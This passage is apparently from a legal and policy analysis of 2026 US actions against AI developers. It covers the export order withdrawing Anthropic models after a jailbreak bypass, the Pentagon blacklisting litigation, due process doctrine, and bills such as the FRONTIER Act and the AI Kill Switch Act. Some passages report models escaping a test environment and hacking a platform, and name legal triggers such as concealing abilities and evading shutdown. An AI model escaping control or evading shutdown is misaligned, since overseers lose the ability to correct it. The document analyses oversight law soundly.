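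The contract gave Legion a stronger claim to be heard than a casual user would have, but the company had asked the court to end an order that Lutnick withdrew a week later. American courts generally dismiss a case once they have nothing left to stop, unless the government could easily do the same thing again. No court appears to have decided whether the order was lawful.

### GPT-5.6 and the claim of a licensing system

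While Anthropic was still negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI had already shown officials what the model could do. Quartz (2026) reports that 20 partners were to get access in a limited release on 26 June, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government was approving access customer by customer.

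Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. But in a blog post quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, OpenAI said such a process should not "become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from businesses and people defending computer networks. The general release followed on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

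R Street calls the Fable order the preclearance system that the executive order had disclaimed. The term doesn't quite fit, because Anthropic had already released the model and nobody had required it to wait. The GPT-5.6 preview looks much more like preclearance, although the government only asked for it. The Center for American Progress and others who speak of licensing in all but name need both events to make their case, because the Fable order showed what could happen to a company that turned down a request, and the GPT-5.6 preview showed a company accepting one.

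The evidence has since become harder to interpret, because the framework that officials had to design by 1 August has not been published. In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that a voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models if large developers declined to take part. It also suggested that Congress consider how the order against Anthropic might affect companies' willingness to comply.

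The framework is voluntary if a company can skip it and launch a powerful model without retaliation; if refusal brings punishment, it is in effect a licensing system. Anthropic is the only developer known to have refused a government request to withdraw a model, and the Commerce Department issued its order the same day. One refusal is weak evidence of a general licensing system, but it is enough to make other developers cautious.

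### Beside a passport withdrawal

MR, whose British passport the Home Secretary cancelled in 2015, makes a useful comparison because both decisions rested on national security.

| | MR's passport | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated ground | Terrorism-related activity and likely travel for more of it | Risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models |
| Notice | None that the judges mention | Hours of talks on the day of the order |
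| Reasons | Brief reasons in the letter, and a summary of the case after sixteen months | A general ground in the letter, with verbal evidence of the bypass |
| Review | Internal review, then a court hearing held partly in secret | Talks with the officials responsible, and very narrow court review |
| Duration | No end date | "Until further notice"; in practice 18 days |
| Others affected | Mainly people close to him | Everyone using the models, including Americans outside the order |

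Anthropic did better than MR on speed and on access to the people deciding its case. It could send a co-founder to see the Commerce Secretary, examine the report behind the accusation and offer a technical fix. These advantages came partly from its size, with Fortune putting its latest valuation at more than $900 billion. The government also had its own reasons to settle, since a long ban might have shaken confidence in American AI. A small developer might have waited much longer for a meeting.

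MR had clearer rules than Anthropic did. He could read the grounds for cancelling a passport before he travelled, and British officials had promised that any withdrawal would be necessary and proportionate. Anthropic had no published standard showing how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government would act, or what would persuade it to lift the order. The four members of Congress asked Lutnick for this information, and asked whether officials had tested other developers' models against the same standard.

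The order differs most from a passport cancellation in its harm to third parties. When a Home Secretary cancels a passport, most of the harm falls on one traveller, and the public gets whatever protection the decision provides. Anthropic said it was recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Security teams were among those who lost access, and Axios reported that the loss of Mythos 5 weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies, so Lutnick's order took a defensive tool away from some of the people he was trying to protect.

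### Speed and arbitrariness

The case for the order is that it worked quickly. Amazon's warning reached officials on Thursday evening, and by Friday night nobody outside Anthropic could use the models. If the bypass had been as dangerous as Sacks believed, a public comment period would have given attackers weeks to use it. The order also ended quickly, after Lutnick eased it in stages, starting with the vetted organisations that posed the least risk.

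Anthropic said on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had written much the same days earlier, and had also asked for protection against political favouritism. The two sides therefore disagreed more about what the government owes a developer when it stops a model than about whether it should be able to stop one.

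Critics suspect Lutnick singled Anthropic out. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities, and that the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is evidence against a simple grudge, because it suggests officials were worried about powerful models in general. But it does not explain why they left GPT-5.5 alone if that model could do what they had objected to in Fable 5.

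The government could have given Anthropic most of the safeguards it lacked without acting any more slowly. Lutnick could have cut off access on Friday and sent a written summary of the evidence on Monday. He could also have set a date for the order to lapse unless he renewed it, and said what kind of fix would end it. Even Philip Agee, whom the government considered a serious threat, got written reasons and the offer of a prompt hearing.

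The demand for immediate compliance made the order broader in practice than Lutnick had written it. Anthropic said this was part of the reason it shut down American accounts. A few more days for domestic customers might have let it set up nationality checks, at least for businesses that already knew who their employees were. The government would have had to accept some risk during those days, because a foreign agent could pose as an American. Officials may have thought that risk too high, but they never explained publicly why it outweighed the disruption to everyone else.

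Chamberlain Hrdlicka warns that officials will be tempted to use such a convenient power again. Phillips-Robins, a critic quoted by Gizmodo, argues that export laws are "not a roving license to ban unsafe products" and that an administration worried about dangerous models should ask Congress for a law about them. Asking Congress is the better way to prepare for the next emergency. But no such law existed on 12 June, so officials who had to act that afternoon could only try persuasion or use export laws, which were designed for another purpose.

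## The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic and what American due process demands

Anthropic was already suing another part of the government when it chose to negotiate over the June export order. In February and March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had tried to cut the company off from government work. Nobody has a right to sell software to the Pentagon, so the lawsuits test what protections the Constitution gives someone who loses a benefit the government never had to provide.

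### From a contract dispute to a blacklist

Judge Rita Lin set out the facts, most of them undisputed, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it made an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

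In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, that Claude could not yet do either job safely. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it disagreed. Meanwhile both sides argued their case in public.

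On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. Trump and Hegseth announced their response on social media the next afternoon, and Anthropic received the formal letters on 4 March.

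| Measure | Effect | Statute | Court ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's directive | Told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology | None cited | Against the government, August |
| Hegseth's contractor ban | Told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic | None | Against the government, August |
| First designation | Shut Anthropic out of contracts for national security systems | 10 USC 3252 | Against the government, August |
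| Second designation | Shut Anthropic out of purchases covered by a 2018 procurement Act | 41 USC 4713 | For the government, September |

Congress passed the first statute in 2010 because it feared that suppliers might slip malicious code or counterfeit parts into military systems. The statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert such a system. The second statute is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Companies challenging an exclusion under that act petition the D.C. Circuit in Washington, according to the legal publication Lawfare, so Anthropic filed that challenge there and took its other claims to Lin's court in San Francisco.

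### The government as a customer

A government can generally choose its suppliers as a private buyer can. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the US Supreme Court said it may "determine those with whom it will deal" and set its own terms. Hegseth complained that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei later told the department that the company did not object to it.

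The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues more generally that a vendor that can withhold, alter or put conditions on a critical technology creates a risk for the military even if it never intends sabotage. That risk is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to call the vendor an adversary, since most software suppliers could do the same.

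The government's lawyers denied that the government was punishing speech. According to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026), they said the designation came from Anthropic's attempt to limit military use of its models, not its open disagreement. They later told Lin that the department would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without saying so publicly. They also pointed out that the department had kept negotiating after the company's public statements.

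Lin agreed that the department could pick another supplier. Neither her temporary injunction in March nor her August judgment required it to use Claude. But the measures went far beyond changing suppliers. Trump's directive covered agencies with no role in defence. Hegseth's ban covered a contractor's private dealings with Anthropic that had nothing to do with the military, and the government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed it.

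### Benefits and the reasons for withdrawing them

American courts limit the reasons for which a government can take away a benefit, even one that nobody is entitled to. The US Supreme Court stated this rule in *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972). Robert Sindermann had taught at a Texas junior college for four years on one-year contracts, and lost his job after publicly disagreeing with the college's governors. The Court held that he could pursue his claim even though he had no right to a new contract. It said that a government may deny a benefit for many reasons, but "there are some reasons upon which the government may not rely", the most important being a person's speech.

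The Court applied the rule to contractors in 1996. Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish for a Kansas county under a contract the county could end at will, and he persistently criticised the county board. The Court held that the board could not end the contract to punish him for this, although courts must weigh the government's interests as a customer.

This rule would stop even a regulator with complete discretion over AI licences from revoking one because the developer had criticised the president. The developer would have to prove that motive, which is usually difficult because officials seldom admit it. Anthropic had unusually good evidence. Hegseth attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric" in a post, and Trump called it a "radical left, woke company". Michael's four-page memo, the only analysis behind the first designation, partly attributed the growing risk to the company's "increasingly hostile manner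 through the press". Two days after writing it, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. At the July hearing she had asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not say yes or no.

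The best evidence for the government is Hegseth's ultimatum, in which he demanded a contract term, not silence. This suggests that Anthropic could have avoided the designation by signing, even if it kept criticising the department. But the government's lawyers weakened this argument by telling Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed. The designation looks like a bargaining tool if signing would have removed the danger, and otherwise the refusal to sign does little to explain it.

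*Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (Dorf on Law, 2026) notes that refusing to take part in something is not necessarily speech, so punishing the refusal does not automatically violate the First Amendment. The post nonetheless treats the officials' insults as near-admissions that Anthropic's views were part of what annoyed them. If a future official kept quiet and cited a safety concern, retaliation would be much harder to prove.

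### What notice would have changed

Lin also ruled that the government had denied Anthropic due process. Anthropic knew that the department disliked its contract terms, but nobody had told the company why officials thought it might commit sabotage. The company first saw Michael's memo after it sued.

The memo warned that Anthropic could switch Claude off or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it on its systems, and that the department and its cloud providers test each new model before anyone uses it. The government's lawyers then dropped the claim and argued that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. Lin replied that the department decides when to install new versions, so it had time to hear from Anthropic before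 acting. A short written exchange in February could have corrected the mistake about remote access.

Due process applied only if Anthropic had lost something that the Constitution protects. Lin relied on the "stigma-plus" doctrine rather than on Anthropic's contracts. The doctrine covers a government label that damages someone's reputation and also takes away a legal right or status. In a 1971 case, for example, notices in liquor shops named people as excessive drinkers and barred anyone from selling to them. Anthropic had a right to compete for federal contracts on the same terms as everyone else, though not a right to win one.

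Lin drew heavily on a D.C. Circuit decision issued nine days earlier. The Pentagon had listed Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, as a Chinese military company. The appeals court held that the government had to notify the company, disclose its unclassified evidence and allow at least a written reply before listing it, unless the government could show a particular need for urgency.

Lin sided with Anthropic on other points but rejected its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not shown clearly enough that he lacked the authority.

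### The opposite answer in Washington

The D.C. Circuit had been unsympathetic from the start, declining on 8 April to suspend the second designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the department obtains AI during a military conflict.

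On 25 September the court upheld that designation by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas found the department had sufficient grounds to see Claude's continued use as a national security risk covered by the Act. He also held that Hegseth had not violated the Constitution, so Anthropic lost on its claims of retaliation and denial of due process. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fitted the Act's definition of a supply chain risk.

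The two statutes partly explain why the courts differed. The 2018 Act normally requires notice and gives the company 30 days to respond, but an agency head can postpone these steps for an urgent national security interest. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, describes the ruling as approving an immediate blacklisting on urgent grounds. Anthropic had argued that Hegseth contradicted this urgency by also wanting it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. The government can reply that an army may depend on a supplier it no longer trusts and need time to replace it. That would explain the six months, but not why the government could not give Anthropic a few days to answer the accusation.

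On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for basing key parts of its reading on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. By late November the court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. Morse thought it probably would, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction had been on hold in another appeals court while both sides waited for the D.C. Circuit's decision.

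For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work its contractors do for it, but Lin's judgment still blocks the wider bans. A developer threatened with revocation on security grounds could find support in either court.

### How the line between rights and privileges gave way

When Van Alstyne wrote about the demise of the right-privilege distinction in 1968, courts were already limiting the reasons for which the government could withdraw a benefit. Over the next eleven years, the US Supreme Court worked out when the holder should also get a hearing.

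Before *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City officials could stop a family's welfare payments and hold a full hearing afterwards. The Supreme Court required the hearing to come first, because someone wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while waiting. It added that the city could not defeat the constitutional challenge by calling welfare a privilege.

*Bell v. Burson* (1971) extended this reasoning to licences. Bell, a Georgia clergyman, needed to drive to reach his rural congregations. A young girl cycled into the side of his car. He had no insurance, so the state moved to suspend his driving licence unless he put up money to cover her family's claim, and it refused to consider whether he was at fault. The Court held that a licence, once issued, can become essential to earning a living, and that Georgia had to consider Bell's likely liability before suspending his.

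The Court set a limit in *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972). David Roth had a one-year contract to teach at a Wisconsin state university, which did not renew it and gave no reasons. The Court said it had "fully and finally rejected the wooden distinction" between rights and privileges, but it still ruled against him. A property interest requires a "legitimate claim of entitlement" from a source such as a statute or contract, and nothing entitled Roth to a second year.

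*Barry v. Barchi* (1979) shows how this works for a business licence. New York racing officials suspended John Barchi, a harness-horse trainer, for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. Barchi had a property interest in his licence because officials could not suspend it at will. The Supreme Court let them suspend him before a full hearing because they had a test result and the state needed to protect the integrity of racing. But it held that the law violated due process because it did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards, so Barchi could have served the whole suspension before anyone ruled on it. The June 2026 order kept Anthropic's public model offline for longer than Barchi's 15-day suspension.

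Under *Roth* and *Barchi*, if Congress let a regulator revoke an AI licence only on listed grounds, developers would have a property interest in the licence and a claim to a hearing. If Congress let the regulator revoke at will, they might have no property interest. This is awkward for anyone who wants AI licences to work like passports, because a regulator with the widest discretion would owe developers the least procedure. A developer could still bring claims based on damage to its reputation or on free speech, as Anthropic did. Congress also could not limit revocation to listed grounds and then abolish the hearing. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the Court held that a legislature decides whether to create an entitlement, but the Constitution sets the minimum procedure for taking it away.

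### Licensing models and the First Amendment

A licence for releasing models could also face a challenge as a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think such a licence would survive that challenge. They favour government approval before release, so they are looking for a legal way to require it as well as assessing the risks.

Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Their main precedent is the case of Daniel Bernstein, an academic who wrote an encryption program in the 1990s and objected to needing an export licence to publish it. A district judge agreed that his source code, which people can read, was a form of speech. The appeals court also ruled for Bernstein on source code, but left open whether the same protection covers object code, which only instructs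 a machine. Mark and Scher read the court as denying that protection. The court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never settled the question. Comparing weights to object code is reasonable, since nobody reads a list of weights to learn the developer's opinions, but the argument depends on a question the court left unanswered.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that people use a model to write, but they expect courts to accept a licensing system as an "administrative" prior restraint if it has enough procedural safeguards. They are much less confident about classifying AI research as secret, which courts would presume unconstitutional unless the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

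Older cases suggest which safeguards a licensing system would need. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide within a short fixed time and to go promptly to court themselves. In a 1988 case about newspaper vending boxes, it struck down a law that let a mayor refuse permits on whatever terms he thought necessary. If courts treated releasing a model as speech, a broad public-interest test like the one for British passports would be very hard to defend.

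Mark and Scher call the due process risks of a licensing system "negligible", but they advise regulators to spell out what entitlement a developer has and when it begins. Congress could choose when it begins. If a regulator had to approve every model that passed certain tests, a developer might gain a protected interest when its model passed. If the regulator could still refuse approval at its discretion, the interest could begin only when it granted the licence, and only if the law restricted revocation. An earlier start would protect a company that had spent heavily on training a model, but would make it harder for the regulator to change its tests when a new danger appeared.

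"Negligible" seems too confident after Lin's judgment. A statute may provide a fair procedure and an official may still skip it.

### The statute on withdrawing licences

Under 5 USC 558(c), part of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wants to suspend or revoke a licence must first tell the holder in writing what facts may justify doing so. It must then give the holder a chance to show that it complies with the law, or to start complying. If a holder applies in time to renew a licence for a continuing activity, the old licence stays valid until the agency decides.

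The statute defines a licence to include approvals, registrations and other forms of permission, so it would cover a future AI licence unless Congress excluded it. It did not help Anthropic in June because the exemption for export controls extends to this section of the statute.

An agency can skip the warning and the second chance if the misconduct is wilful, as when a developer knowingly ignores a condition of its licence, or if public health, interest or safety requires it. A regulator worried about a dangerous model would nearly always invoke the second exception, so section 558(c) would help developers most with ordinary breaches, such as late incident reports. Neither exception removes the constitutional duty to provide a hearing, although a real emergency may allow the hearing to come later.

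### A worked example

Courts decide how much procedure the Constitution requires with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits. The test weighs three things:

- the private interest at stake;
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much extra safeguards would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost of delay and of running the procedure.

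Eldridge lost because the Court thought that disability claimants were usually less desperate than people on welfare, that the evidence was mostly written medical reports, and that he could recover back payments if he won.

Suppose a company holds a deployment licence that a regulator may suspend only for serious danger. Its hosted model has 40 million users. On Monday a researcher reports a prompt that seems to make the model write working attacks on hospital networks. The regulator could show the company the evidence and decide on Wednesday, or suspend the licence immediately and hold a hearing afterwards.

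The private interest is substantial because a company cannot recover lost days of business, whereas Eldridge could recover his benefits. The users have a weaker claim to a hearing. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that residents of a nursing home had no right to a hearing before the government withdrew the home's authorisation, because their loss was indirect. The 40 million users would probably get no hearing either, though the regulator should still count their losses when deciding what serves the public.

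The risk of a mistake depends on the evidence. The company can run the prompt within hours, check whether the attacks work and test whether older models produce the same thing. A brief written reply is therefore very valuable, while a trial with live witnesses might add little in the first few days.

The government's interest depends on what could happen before Wednesday. If only the researcher knows the prompt, the regulator can warn the company confidentially and the danger is small, but waiting two days could be disastrous if criminals are already using it.

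Suppose, for illustration, that the regulator sees a 30% chance that the danger is real, and that either procedure reaches the right answer. If a hearing comes first, a dangerous model stays online for two days, so the public can expect 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 days of harm. If the regulator suspends first and the ruling comes ten days later, a safe model stays offline for those ten days, so users can expect 0.7 × 10 = 7 days of lost service. Suspending first is then better only if a day of harm is more than about 12 times as bad as a day of lost service. If the ruling comes after two days, that threshold falls to a little over two.

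Judges do not calculate like this, but the calculation illustrates why *Barchi* required a prompt hearing. The sooner the hearing comes, the easier it is to justify acting first. In this example, if the regulator has evidence that people are already exploiting the flaw, it should suspend immediately, give the company that evidence the same day and rule within a few days. Without such evidence, it should give the company until Wednesday. It could also order the company to block the particular prompt in the meantime, which would protect the hospitals with little disruption to everyone else.

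## American proposals for licences and suspension orders

The hospital example assumed that Congress had created a deployment licence and listed the grounds for suspending it. Congress had passed no such law by December 2026. Some of the many proposals would require a licence before release, and others would let an official stop a model afterwards.

### Licences before release

In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to take the licence away. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed an independent body to license companies that build advanced general-purpose models. Congress enacted neither proposal, and in May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

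Blumenthal and Hawley tried again in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill covers any model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. It addresses risks including loss of control, weaponisation by foreign adversaries, "scheming behavior" and serious erosion of civil liberties. To deploy such a model, a developer would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme, and the department could ask for the code, training data and weights. A developer who deployed one without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day.

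This is only part of a licensing system, because the bill requires developers to submit to testing but sets no standard that their models must reach. The Energy Secretary issues no permission and so has none to withdraw. A company that cooperated fully and got terrible results could apparently still release its model. The Secretary would use the test results to propose a permanent system to Congress, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

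ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, proposed in *A Narrow Path* (2024) that a national regulator should license large training runs, the data centres that host them, and major new uses of models it had already approved. Before a training run, the developer would have to predict the model's capabilities and describe the safeguards and shutdown mechanisms. Because the licences would be separate, the regulator could respond to a problem by withdrawing permission for one use without closing a data centre. Licensing training runs would also involve the government before a dangerous model existed, and so before anyone could steal it.

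Dario Amodei's essay of June 2026 called for a fair statutory way to block unsafe releases. Senate negotiators were working on something similar in September. Stan names them as John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would let a company go to federal court to challenge a decision to block its model. They had not settled how much power the government would have and were still arguing about who would run the safety tests.

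A power to block releases is effectively a licensing requirement if the developer must wait for officials to decide. If the developer can instead go ahead once a fixed period has passed without an objection, silence counts as consent, and the release can proceed even if officials haven't finished deciding.

### Why an "FDA for AI" is hard to build

Supporters of licensing often point to the Food and Drug Administration, which keeps a new medicine off the American market until trials have shown that it is safe and effective. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the agency, and Carson Ezell concluded in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that a simple copy of drug approval would suit frontier AI badly.

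One difficulty is defining the product. The FDA approves a particular compound at particular doses for particular conditions, but an AI developer keeps retraining its model, connecting it to new tools and changing its filters, and customers adapt it further. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model with different safeguards. A licensing authority would have had to decide whether they needed one licence or two, and whether the filter that Anthropic added in June made Fable 5 a new product. Developers will have to wait to release safety fixes if every change needs approval, but if hardly any do, the version that the authority approved will soon no longer be in use.

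Carpenter and Ezell's other main doubt is whether regulators can measure AI's harms as they measure a drug's. A drug trial might find that three patients in a thousand developed liver damage, and a regulator can weigh that figure against the benefits. Many of the harms people fear from AI involve Knightian uncertainty, meaning nobody has a sound basis for assigning them a probability. Testers can establish that a model helped with one attack, but no trial can measure the rate of a disaster that has never happened. Carpenter and Ezell also point out that risks may spread from one system to another, and that developers, cloud companies and users share responsibility for what a model does.

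Carpenter and Ezell think that experience with lighter rules and better testing methods could make an approval system more workable. But even a mature approval system needs a way to stop a product it has approved. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its manufacturer withdrew it five years later after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

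The most detailed proposal for stopping a model is in the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five original co-sponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Most of the bill deals with publishing safety plans, reporting incidents and paying for audits, with heavier duties for larger companies. Developers would not need approval to release a model.

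The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would license only inspectors, called "independent verification organizations". Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed inspector. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would issue these licences and have to revoke them on listed grounds, such as a loss of independence from the AI industry. An inspector who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce.

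Under section 8, the Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, its deployment or the developer's own use of it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to involve one of three things:

- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
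- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- the model escaping the control of its developer or user.

The bill sets a high bar for the size of the harm but a surprisingly low one for its timing. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. On a literal reading, a model that poses a risk today of a disaster five years away would meet that definition. If the sponsors mean harm that could happen within days or weeks, the definition needs to say so.

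The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, and it takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer normally gets notice first, with a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the danger is too immediate for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing and promptly afterwards offer the chance to fix the problem. A provisional order lasts no more than 45 days, and the Secretary cannot issue another on essentially the same facts.

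To continue the restrictions under a final order, the Secretary must make a full written finding, with the facts and the main reasons, while the provisional order is still in force. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. A model could therefore stay offline for years, although the Secretary would have to justify this about four times a year. The finding must include a technical assessment if the Secretary has published methods for making one, so a Secretary who wants to avoid this constraint has a reason not to publish any.

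Every order must describe the danger with "reasonable particularity", set a timeline for compliance and state what would end the order. If the developer could remove the danger, the order must describe how. The Secretary may limit the order to certain users, uses or channels, or to versions of the model that lack a particular safeguard. Once the developer meets the stated conditions, or the model no longer presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary must lift the order to that extent. A developer can apply for this and should get an answer within 14 days.

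The two-stage order resembles the provisional withdrawal that XH's barrister proposed for British passports.

An order binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them, which would include a cloud company reselling the model. It also covers modified versions, and later models trained largely on the restricted model's output. These clauses are meant to solve Carpenter and Ezell's problem of defining the product. They do not solve the problem of open weights, because a stranger running a downloaded copy is not acting with the developer.

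A company that defies an order can owe up to $10 million per violation per day. Anyone who does so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

### The hearing and the courts

The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The government must hand over all the information it relied on. It must also justify the order, so the developer does not have to prove that its model is safe. Section 8 does not exempt classified material from this disclosure. Intelligence agencies would probably want an exemption before they contributed evidence, and the developer could then get only a summary, as MR did.

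To meet the government's burden of proof, the Secretary needs only "adequate evidence", which the bill does not define. Federal procurement rules use the same phrase for suspending contractors, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. The Secretary, or a hearing officer chosen by the Secretary, decides whether the evidence meets this standard.

Under section 8, no court may review or suspend a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the sponsors' own account, leaves this out, though it is accurate about most of the section and mentions "exclusive judicial review" in the federal district court in Washington. If the Secretary lifts the provisional order or lets it lapse, there will never be a final one. A Secretary could therefore keep a model offline for six weeks on thin evidence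 without a judge ever deciding whether that was lawful.

The bill lets courts hear a claim that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's "structure or authority", violates the Constitution. That would cover an argument that Congress had no constitutional authority to create the power. It does not clearly cover Anthropic's argument against the Pentagon, that particular officials had used their powers to punish its speech. Courts might hear such a case anyway, because judges are reluctant to conclude that Congress has barred them from hearing constitutional claims, but the sponsors could remove the doubt by adding a sentence.

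The developer is in a much stronger position once an order is final. The court must set a timetable within ten days of the lawsuit being filed, and the order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it. The court can overturn an order that is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or contrary to law. Congress exempted export controls from this kind of review.

Congress would also get a copy of every order within three days and a report twice a year. The public would see less, because the Secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders when they are issued.

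The summary describes section 8 as the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill applies this even to the President, and lets a developer sue if officials impose such a restriction another way. But the rule covers only action taken "in whole or in substantial part" on that ground. An official who cited espionage or military procurement would claim that the rule did not apply, and the developer would have to persuade a judge that catastrophic risk was also a substantial reason for the restriction.

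### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, two days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face on their own (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026).

Lieu and Moran's best idea is to require companies, before any emergency, to keep a working means of slowing, suspending or shutting down their systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security would have to issue the detailed rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act assumes that a developer who receives an order can obey it. That assumption is fair for an ordinary hosted model, but less safe for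 a model that has copied itself elsewhere or is running inside thousands of customers' systems.

| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | The Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence |
| Trigger | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Concealing abilities or evading shutdown; conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage; loss of control |
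| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations in training | Over $100 million in computing costs, plus a revenue test |
| Duty to keep a shutdown capability | None in section 8 | Yes |
| Maximum daily fine | $10 million per violation | $20 million for defying an emergency order, $2 million for other breaches |

The triggers in the Kill Switch Act mostly concern what a model does by itself. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that a "loss-of-control scenario" means a risky action that the developer did not intend. How much this covers depends largely on how officials interpret "risky", since coding agents already do unintended things such as deleting the wrong files.

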